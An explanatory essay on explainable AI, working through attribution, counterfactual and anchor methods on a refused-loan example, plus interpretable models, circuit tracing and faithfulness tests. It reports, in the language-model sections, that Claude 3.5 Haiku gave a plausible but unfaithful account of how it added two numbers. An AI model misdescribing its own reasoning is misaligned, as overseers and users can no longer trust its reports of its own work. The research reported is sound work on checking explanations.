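# Explainable AI: what explanations deliver and how they differ from answerability

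## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and who asks for one?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that develops methods for telling people why an AI system produced a given output. Much of the interest in it comes from systems that help decide things about people, such as who gets a job interview, whether a scan shows signs of cancer, or how likely a convict is to reoffend. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the people who work with such systems can often see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between.

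A person is answerable for a decision when others can appropriately demand that she justify it and she is bound to respond. Someone can explain a decision without answering for it in this sense, but the two are easy to confuse because both begin with somebody asking "why?"

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, defines an explanation as "a human-interpretable description of the process" by which a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which one can explain how a system works in general without mentioning any single decision. The explanation must also let an observer tell how far a given input influenced the output, by stating at least one of three things: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain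 factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently.

### From data to a score, and from a score to a decision

A learned model is a mathematical function whose details nobody wrote by hand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the standard procedure, supervised learning. Researchers gather examples, each of which pairs an instance *x* with its correct label *y*: a picture of an animal with the animal's name or, in lending, an old application with a note of whether the borrower repaid. They also choose a family of functions to search through. With a neural network, the family consists of layers of simple units, or "neurons". Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed "activation" function:

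output = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Each setting of the weights gives a different function *f*_w. Researchers compare these functions using a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the true label. A common one is the squared difference, (*y* − *f*_w(*x*))². Training starts from some initial weights and adjusts them in steps, each chosen to reduce the loss on the training examples. Researchers then test the trained function on examples kept out of training. If it does well, it usually goes into use.

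In lending, a model typically outputs a number, such as a score or an estimated probability of default. That number leads to a decision only once people set a threshold and settle what happens on either side of it. A refusal therefore always depends on at least two things, the model's score and the threshold. People also chose the training examples and what the labels should record.

### Why many models are opaque

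An opaque model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow by inspection. The obvious cause is scale. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) describe functions with millions of interdependent internal values, and Baum and colleagues add that these values do not correspond to concepts a person would recognise. Even an engineer at the company that built the network could print out every weight and still not understand how it produced its output.

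Stein and Raidl use the term "prediction opacity" for our ignorance of which real-world patterns the learned function encodes. They distinguish it from learning opacity, which is our poor understanding of how training produced the weights. Training is sensitive to the starting weights and to the data. Because these sensitivities are part of how neural networks learn, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity may be irreducible. Someone who wants to know about a single decision mostly faces prediction opacity.

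*Data over dialogue* (2025) restates Jenna Burrell's 2016 distinction among three sources of opacity: intentional concealment, the audience's lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human-scale reasoning. A court can order a company to disclose what it conceals, and an expert can interpret for a lay person, but neither remedy does much about the mismatch, which most XAI research addresses.

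The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think the mismatch gets too much attention. The organisation that makes the decisions also picks the kind of model, so it controls how inscrutable the model is. They argue that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse, and that even with an inscrutable one, a company can disclose what the system is meant to achieve and what data went into it. On this view, opacity is partly the organisation's choice, and can be convenient for it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, are less hopeful about simple models, because when the inputs are text or images, an equally good simple model can be very hard to find and may not exist. If the difference depends on the kind of input, I expect both papers are right about different cases. A lender working from a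 short table of facts would then have much less excuse for using an inscrutable model than a hospital working from scans.

### Three questions in one word

Baum and colleagues imagine a company whose automated hiring system ranks an applicant, April, last and screens her out. April asks why. She may want to know what caused the ranking, including which facts about her lowered it and what would have raised it. She may want to know what the company was trying to achieve by setting the system up this way, or what makes it right to turn her down. The company could answer the first two questions and still have no justification for rejecting her. Suppose the system ranked April last because she is a Black woman. That fully explains what caused the ranking, and the company may have had an ordinary aim, such as saving its recruiters' time, but the rejection was still wrong.

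XAI methods address the causal question. For a single decision, this means asking what in the input produced the output, or what would have happened if the input had been different. *Position* (2026) treats both as questions about causes.

Even a causal "why?" can have many true answers. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) ask why a certain car is red. One answer is that it reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, another is that someone painted it red, and a third is that the dealer had no other colour in stock. A physics class wants to hear about wavelengths, while a friend who knows that the owner dislikes red wants to hear about the dealer. Besold and Uckelman count a reason as an explanation only if it is at least approximately true, is relevant to the purpose of the question, and enables the hearer to act in a more informed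 way. By that standard, telling a rejected borrower that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" explains little, as does telling a child who wanted more candy "because I said so".

### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify

Philosophers have terms for the other two questions. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration somebody acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and for an honest Chancellor it may be the motivating reason too. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her motive does not count in favour of the tax, but the reduction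 in obesity still does. Somebody deciding whether the tax is a good idea therefore has to look at its effect on obesity, while the Chancellor's motives matter for deciding whether to trust her.

There can also be normative reasons both for and against the same decision. A joke may be worth telling because it is funny, but the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to tell it. A justification therefore has to give reasons for the decision and show that the reasons against it do not outweigh them, which is why it takes the form of an argument that others can dispute.

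When an organisation uses AI to make a decision, its aims are motivating reasons, because people there acted on them. Whatever makes the decision right is a normative reason. The cause of the output may be neither, since a weight in a network can raise a score without being a consideration anyone acted on.

Baum and colleagues explore whether XAI could supply a system's reasons for its recommendation, much as a colleague might give hers. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that giving someone's reasons means showing the decision in a favourable light from that person's point of view, which requires recognisable concerns and beliefs that black-box models lack. Graff prefers to treat XAI outputs as causal explanations, and warns that talk of a model's reasons may lead users to rely on it too much. Whether or not models have reasons, knowing how an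 output depends on the inputs does not settle whether it should depend on them in that way. In an example from Babic and colleagues, an algorithm allocates donor organs by legitimate factors, properly weighed, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anybody can understand this rule, and would lose trust in the algorithm as a result.

Computer scientists make a similar distinction, but less consistently. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which does not necessarily describe how the system made it. But *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of "explanation" or "justification". A product advertised as offering "explanations" may therefore offer either.

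### Who asks, and where the field came from

Most requests for an explanation come from four groups. Users, such as a doctor with a diagnostic tool, want to know when to rely on an output. Engineers want to find faults, and regulators want to check that a system complies with the law. Affected persons, the people the system helps to make decisions about, want to know whether they were treated fairly and what they can do about the decision.

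People do not ask for an explanation of every decision. Explanations take time, and a doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor would see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society tends to demand an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when there is something to gain from discovering a mistake, and when there is some reason to suspect one.

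XAI is older than the neural networks that made it well known. Early expert systems, programs that applied rules written by people, could explain a conclusion by putting the relevant rules into words. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, reports that this proved inadequate and that developers began to add justifications, meaning arguments for the particular decision. Researchers argued that justifications made people more willing to adopt the systems. The review also warns that a justification can be meant more to persuade the user than to convey knowledge.

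Machine learning replaced the hand-written rules. In 2015 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, formulated a programme on explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, gives its goal as helping end users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning, the programme's manager, had earlier listed questions that such a user would have in mind, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2017). In these questions, the operator is addressing the machine.

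Data protection law brought the people subject to automated decisions into the debate. While the European Union was drafting the General Data Protection Regulation, lawyers and computer scientists argued over whether these people should have a "right to explanation". Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017) read the final text as requiring explanations only in very limited contexts. Taylor (2023) raises a philosophical difficulty in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that the motives for wanting such a right often call for information about reasons, which automated systems may be unable to provide.

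### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants only on whether their income is high or low and whether their file shows a missed payment. The lender approves every applicant who scores above 65.

| Income | Missed payment on file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | 90 | Approve |
| High | One | 70 | Approve |
| Low | None | 66 | Approve |
| Low | One | 50 | Refuse |

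A woman with a low income applies for a loan. Her file shows one missed payment, so she scores 50 and the lender refuses her. She says she made the payment.

Real credit models are far larger, and people may not be able to follow them, but nothing in this example needs to stay hidden. The lender could give her a perfect explanation, with the whole table, the threshold and the entries in her file, all accurate and in words she understands. If she then knew exactly what produced the refusal, what would she still lack?

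## How do explanation methods work, and what does each one tell you?

A lender can rarely explain its model with a four-row table. If the model takes hundreds of inputs, the lender will usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, whose spam filter has just caught an email. She might wonder why the filter caught this email, why it disagrees with her, or what makes an email spam. Renftle and colleagues argue that current methods help only with questions that amount to asking how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes people understand. Even a perfect description of the filter would not tell Alice what makes an email spam, because that question is about email rather than the filter.

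Explanation methods simplify a model in many ways, and the refused borrower would learn something different from each. Her lender's model has only four possible scores (90, 70, 66 and 50), so we can work out by hand what she would learn.

### Shapley values

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. The best-known way to calculate the shares is the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the SHAP method on this formula, treating the inputs as players and the model's output as the payoff.

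The calculation needs a reference, meaning a case to compare the applicant with. Start from the reference and replace its inputs with the applicant's, one at a time, noting how far each replacement moves the score. The size of a move can depend on which replacements came earlier, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. As a formula, the share of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

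*F* is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Compare the refused woman with the applicant who scores 90:

| Order of replacement | Effect of low income | Effect of missed payment |
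|---|---|---|
| Income first | 90 → 66, or −24 | 66 → 50, or −16 |
| Missed payment first | 70 → 50, or −20 | 90 → 70, or −20 |
| Average | −22 | −18 |

The two shares add up to −40, the whole gap between 90 and 50. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent input get no share, and that an input's share never fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties. This is a good reason to average over orders, but the proof assumes that someone has already defined what it means for an input to be absent.

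The choice of reference can change the attributions. We can compare the same woman with a low-income applicant who has a clean file and scores 66. Their incomes are the same, so income now gets 0 and the missed payment gets −16. Both explanations are correct, so a lender could truthfully tell her that her income lowered her score by 22 points or that it had no effect. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, conclude that an attribution explains an output only in contrast to the chosen reference.

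Software often uses an average over many people as the reference. Merrick and Taly show that, for a large family of these methods, this gives the same shares as comparing the applicant with each person separately and averaging the results. If the lender had equal numbers of all four kinds of applicant, the average score would be 69, and the woman's shares would be −10.5 for income and −8.5 for the missed payment. But nobody can score 69 under this model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out more generally that the average output may not correspond to any possible case, so it may not be what anyone expected in place of the actual result.

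Methods also differ in how they fill in the absent inputs. Merrick and Taly invent a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores whether the applicant can lift. In the company's data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined assigns 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. Lifting gets a share because SHAP fills in the missing inputs from people who resemble the applicant, and in this data anyone who lifts well is a man. KernelSHAP, a common way of approximating SHAP, ignores that correlation and assigns 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. A third method, which treats all combinations of inputs as equally likely, assigns 0.50 and 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, say that every attribution depends on assumptions of this kind and that anyone who publishes one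 should report them.

A Shapley value therefore measures how much an input contributed to the difference between her score and the reference. It doesn't show how much she could raise her score by changing that input. Her income's Shapley value relative to the 90-point applicant is −22, but a high income would add only 20 points to her score because the missed payment would still be on file.

### LIME

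Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* Their idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight.

LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from an email, and runs the model on each. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the outputs of the real model *f*. The aim is to minimise

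Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

where *z* runs over the altered copies, π(*z*) is the weight and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as a ban on using more than ten words.

Suppose the weights fall off so steeply that only the refused woman and her two nearest neighbours count. Each neighbour differs from her in one respect. One has a high income and scores 70, and the other has a clean file and scores 66. The fitted model is then 50 points, plus 20 for a high income, plus 16 for a clean file. It predicts 86 for somebody with both, whose real score is 90. If that fourth applicant counted as much as the others, the fitted effects would be 22 and 18, so whoever sets the width of the neighbourhood can change the explanation without changing the model. The effects of 22 and 18 match the sizes of the Shapley values against the 90-point reference. Lundberg and Lee show that with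 the right weights, LIME's regression gives the Shapley values exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues had picked their weights by rule of thumb.

LIME can still be very useful to an engineer. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted messages from online newsgroups into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen examples. LIME picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be seen from its accuracy score.

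The refused woman would get the simple formula that best imitates the model for people like her. She would not learn how similar those people have to be, or whether any simple formula fits. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one may not, because a model can be highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. The features used to build the explanation can also be unsuitable. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", a list of important patches will not reveal that it relies on colour, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

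### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) aims for explanations that people can act on without learning how a model works inside. In its example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got the loan if he had earned £45,000.

Finding such a statement resembles training with the roles swapped. The weights stay fixed, and a search program adjusts the applicant's details *x* until it finds a similar person *x′* for whom the model gives the desired output *y′*. The program minimises

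λ (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *d* is the distance between the real applicant and the imagined one. Raising λ makes it costlier to miss the target, and the program keeps raising it until the output is close enough to *y′*. For *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data, and adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change a few inputs and leave the others alone.

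The changes a counterfactual search finds depend heavily on the distance measure *d*. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and then searched for changes to a student's inputs that would produce an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With an unscaled distance, the search returned a grade average of 5.3, which is off the usual four-point scale. After they scaled the inputs, it returned 3.4 and an exam score of about 33. Both results also changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that race affected the network's predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race made no difference, because it describes only one way to a better result.

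The loan example has the same problem. With a high income the woman would score 70, and with a clean file she would score 66, so either change alone gets her the loan. Each counterfactual changes a single input, and which is "nearest" depends on how the lender scales income against missed payments. The lender may therefore report only that she would have got the loan with a high income. That is true, but it would not lead her to the missed payment on her file, which she could dispute because she says she paid. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for reasons like this.

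People also read more into a counterfactual than it contains. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she needs $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also do, and that being two years older makes no difference. With a complicated model, both can be false. The paper proposes that lenders attach a card stating how far the advice holds. For a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card's advice is to build up savings of 100 marks, with the unexpected condition that the applicant does not open a checking account.

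A counterfactual identifies one change that would have produced a different decision. It does not establish which other changes would have worked, or whether it is reasonable to expect the person to make any of them.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME with Anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that fits the case being explained and nearly always leads to the same decision, whatever else is true of the person. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an anchor by its coverage, the probability that a random person satisfies the rule, and its precision, the probability that someone who satisfies it gets the same decision.

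If the four kinds of applicant are again equally common, the rule "low income" covers half of them, but the lender refuses only half of those, so the rule's precision is 0.5. The rule "missed payment" has the same coverage and precision. "Low income and a missed payment" covers a quarter of all applicants and has a precision of 1. An anchor would therefore name both facts, while a counterfactual could name only one. Both explanations are correct, because the lender refuses only applicants with both facts, and changing either would have reversed the decision.

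Precision depends on who applies as well as on the model. If 95 in every 100 low-income applicants had missed a payment, "low income" alone would have a precision of 0.95, and the lender could offer it as the explanation without changing any scores. An anchor therefore identifies which facts about her were enough to make this decision almost certain, given the people who apply. It does not show which of those facts she would have to change.

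### Saliency maps

Every pixel in a photograph is an input, so a list of inputs makes little sense. A saliency map is a picture of the same size that highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker.

The gradient can be zero even when the output depends on the input. Suppose an output equals its input until the input reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would fall to 0 if the input were 0. Integrated Gradients addresses this by following a straight line from a reference image to the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In the example, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so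 the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives 1, which is the full rise in the output.

The choice of reference matters here as much as it does for Shapley values. If the reference is an all-black image, a black pixel in the input gets no credit because it matches the reference, even if the model depends on that pixel.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of what saliency maps leave out. For a photograph of a husky, a network's map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" is nearly identical to its map of the evidence for "transverse flute", because both highlight the dog. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label make the method look better than it is. A doctor with a saliency map of a scan would know which region affected the output most, and could notice if the model had relied on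 a printed label in the corner, but she would not know how the model had used that region.

### Models that people can read directly

Günther and colleagues define precisely how much anyone can conclude from an explanation of a single decision. Before the woman gets an explanation, she knows only that the model is one of those that would give her a score of 50. Afterwards she can rule out every model that would have led to a different explanation. The researchers call an explanation informative if this also narrows down how the model could treat other people.

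Günther and colleagues proved that many popular explanations fail this test if the model can be arbitrarily complicated. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the woman knows only that the model is a smooth function, and SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if she knows only that it is a decision tree. A smooth function can have any slope at her position and behave quite differently a short distance away. The explanations become informative once she also knows that the model is simple in some way, such as having a limit on how fast its output can change or, for a tree, having only a few levels. They suspect that only simple models allow useful explanations of every decision.

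Rudin had already concluded in 2018 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use a model simple enough to read. Her examples include short lists of rules, small decision trees and scorecards that fit on an index card. She argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation can even reproduce a model's predictions from inputs the model does not use. If a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, which correlate with race in American data, an explanation method could imitate it fairly well with a rule based on race.

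Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in which each input already means something. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, which needs more than 130 inputs. Entering that many inputs also introduces errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

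*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why this should be so, and when it isn't. The Rashomon effect means that many different models fit the same data about equally well. It is strong when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can turn out differently, as they clearly do in loan repayment. Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so the set of good models is large, and a large set is likely to include a simple one. When Rudin tried to predict manhole fires in New York, no complex method did better than a simple statistical formula. Images don't have this kind of noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and complicated networks dominate there and in language.

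Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, disagree with Rudin, citing new data. They measured how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing would give 0.5. Four opaque models averaged 0.917. A readable model that adds up one curve per input reached 0.900. They also built a predictor only from SHAP explanations of the opaque models, which reached 0.895. They argue that an organisation can therefore keep the more accurate model and lose very little of what a readable one would have shown.

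Their figures can support the opposite conclusion. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap between the additive predictors and the opaque models to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Explanations that add up one curve per input cannot convey these, so the opaque model's extra 0.017 comes from behaviour that the explanation omits. A lender might still want that improvement, but could not claim to have explained where it comes from. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their numbers do not settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions.

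Choosing a readable model takes some work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen kinds of readable model on 216 datasets. Two kinds were fairly consistently the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, there was no stable ranking, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that search for the smallest possible model also took much longer to train.

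A readable model shows exactly how the lender scores everyone. The refused woman already has one in the four-row table. She can see from it that a low income lowers the score by 24 points on a clean file and by 20 points otherwise, but not why a low income should lower the score at all.

### Language models

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that Rudin's advice no longer helps in many institutions, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes letting the language model read and write but moving the reasoning into a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which facts depend on which and with what probability. For a benefit claim, experts would draw up a network covering employment, income, residency and contributions. The language model would extract these facts from the claimant's letter, and the network would calculate how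 likely it is that the claimant qualifies. A claimant who was refused could then point to the step she disagrees with. Leonelli admits that the translation from letter to network is still unsolved. If the language model misreads the letter, the reasoning will start from the wrong facts, even though every step is readable.

Most people who want an explanation from a language model ask it for one. The model writes this self-explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from the text so far. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the calculation that produced the earlier answer.

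Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word depends on the words before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer, while reasons written after the answer cannot have affected it. Suppose a bank employee pastes an application into a chatbot, which replies "refuse". She asks why, and it cites a missed payment. That reply may be sensible, but it only shows her what the model writes when asked to explain a refusal. To find out whether the missed payment made a difference, she could delete it from the application and run the model again, which amounts to looking for a counterfactual.

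Researchers at the companies that build these models have also tried to follow the calculation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe one approach in *Circuit Tracing*. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model using many more units, only a few of which are active at any time. They call these units features and label each one by reading the passages that activate it. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the next word, then graph the strongest links. To test the graph, they suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

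In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has long since replaced. They gave the model an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital. But the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the method does not show how the model determines which earlier words to draw on.

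OpenAI researchers have tried to make the network itself easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They could then isolate the few parts that perform a specific task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text in a computer program. The sparser models were less capable for their size, so the trade-off between interpretability and performance that Rudin disputes for noisy tables of data does appear here.

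Circuit tracing produces a graph of the internal steps that led from a particular prompt to the model's output. For a model that handles loan applications, a good enough graph could show that a feature representing the applicant's neighbourhood contributed to a refusal, but not whether neighbourhood is an acceptable reason to refuse anyone.

Tracing also lets researchers compare a model's explanation of itself with its calculation. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku add 36 and 59. In the graph, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

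## Are the explanations true to the model?

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Haiku's account of its sum was plausible, because the answer was right and most people learn to add by carrying the 1, but it did not describe how the network had reached 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the circuit-tracing research for general readers, suggests why the account was plausible but not faithful. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to develop its own internal way of doing arithmetic.

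Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is usually no correct account of the decision to compare the explanation with. The refused woman's lender is an exception, since its whole model fits in a table and anyone can check a claim about it. With a large network, anyone who had such an account would not need an explanation method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) discusses one substitute, called "remove and retrain", in which researchers delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model without them, and measure how much worse it performs. This requires access to the model, which people who rely on post-hoc methods often lack. It also tests the retrained model rather than the one that made the decision.

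In many other tests, researchers set up a case where they already know part of the right answer. They may destroy what the model has learned and check whether the explanation changes, or plant a cause of the model's output and check whether it appears in the explanation.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took image-recognition networks and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as those weights are replaced. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while working back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised.

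Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in a picture, as if the network had learned what digits look like. In the researchers' medical comparison, if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have shown how scans relate to diagnoses.

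Maps like these can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. An edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model, produced very similar pictures. Even with Integrated Gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had scrambled many of the model's layers. The map's signed values had lost nearly all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the scrambling began, but a person looking at the map could easily have missed this.

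*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. They therefore knew which object determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so failing the original version does not show that a method is useless everywhere. But even with these pictures, the researchers could check only whether a map highlights the right object, and for ordinary photographs nobody knows what the correct map would be.

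### When methods disagree

People who cannot check an explanation directly often compare it with another one. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the explanations often disagreed. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

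The data scientists minded if two methods named different inputs as the most important, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They accepted different numbers, because the methods' numbers measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three inputs score 0.6. Across four datasets, six explanation methods and eight models, the methods often disagreed.

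The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two explanations can disagree even when both are faithful to the model. In the refused woman's Shapley values, income ranks above the missed payment if the reference is the applicant who scores 90, and below it if the reference is the one who scores 66. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different applicants, so a data scientist who reads each one as "what mattered most" will see a contradiction. Running more methods and taking a vote would not help, because the result would depend on what the chosen methods measure.

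Even a single method can give different results for the same person. With hundreds of inputs, a program can't go through every order of replacement, so approximations such as KernelSHAP often use a random sample, and two runs may give somewhat different shares. A larger sample reduces this difference, but it doesn't remove the differences that come from using another reference or another way of filling in absent inputs. Getting the same answer by rerunning SHAP with the same settings therefore checks only the sampling. An organisation can also manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide what its model uses.

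### What a faithful explanation can leave open

An explanation can be completely faithful to the model and still be useless. If the lender explained the woman's score by telling her that the model had given her 50 points, the explanation would be accurate, but she would learn nothing. Günther and colleagues use this kind of case to motivate their test, under which an explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other people.

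An example from Günther and colleagues shows how a less obvious explanation can fail. Suppose a lender's score rises in a straight line with income, and somebody adds tiny wiggles to the line, none larger than a hundredth of a point. The scores barely change, but the slope at any given income could now be anything, because even a tiny wiggle can be steep. An explanation that correctly reports the slope at the woman's income could therefore give a negative number, even though earning £1,000 more would raise her score. If all she knows is that the line may have wiggles, she can learn nothing from the slope about other people's scores. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so asking for a few more would not help her.

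Their test is lenient. An explanation passes even if it restricts the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around the person, so passing does not make it useful. Some stronger guarantees help with complicated models. If an anchor has a precision of exactly 1, everyone who satisfies the rule gets the same decision (leaving aside cases with zero probability), which is informative even for a decision tree of unlimited depth. A counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest is also informative, because nobody closer to the applicant gets a different decision. In practice, search programs usually look for a near counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

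Explanation cards are meant to supply the missing guarantees. An applicant could learn from the loan card how far its advice about savings would hold. Günther and colleagues also designed a card for a doctor who uses a model to predict chronic heart disease and gets a SHAP value for each input. For a 43-year-old patient, the value for age is −0.22. With some models, similar patients of the same age do not get similar values, though the doctor might assume they would. In one example, a patient's 50 nearest neighbours included people of almost the same age whose values for age had opposite signs.

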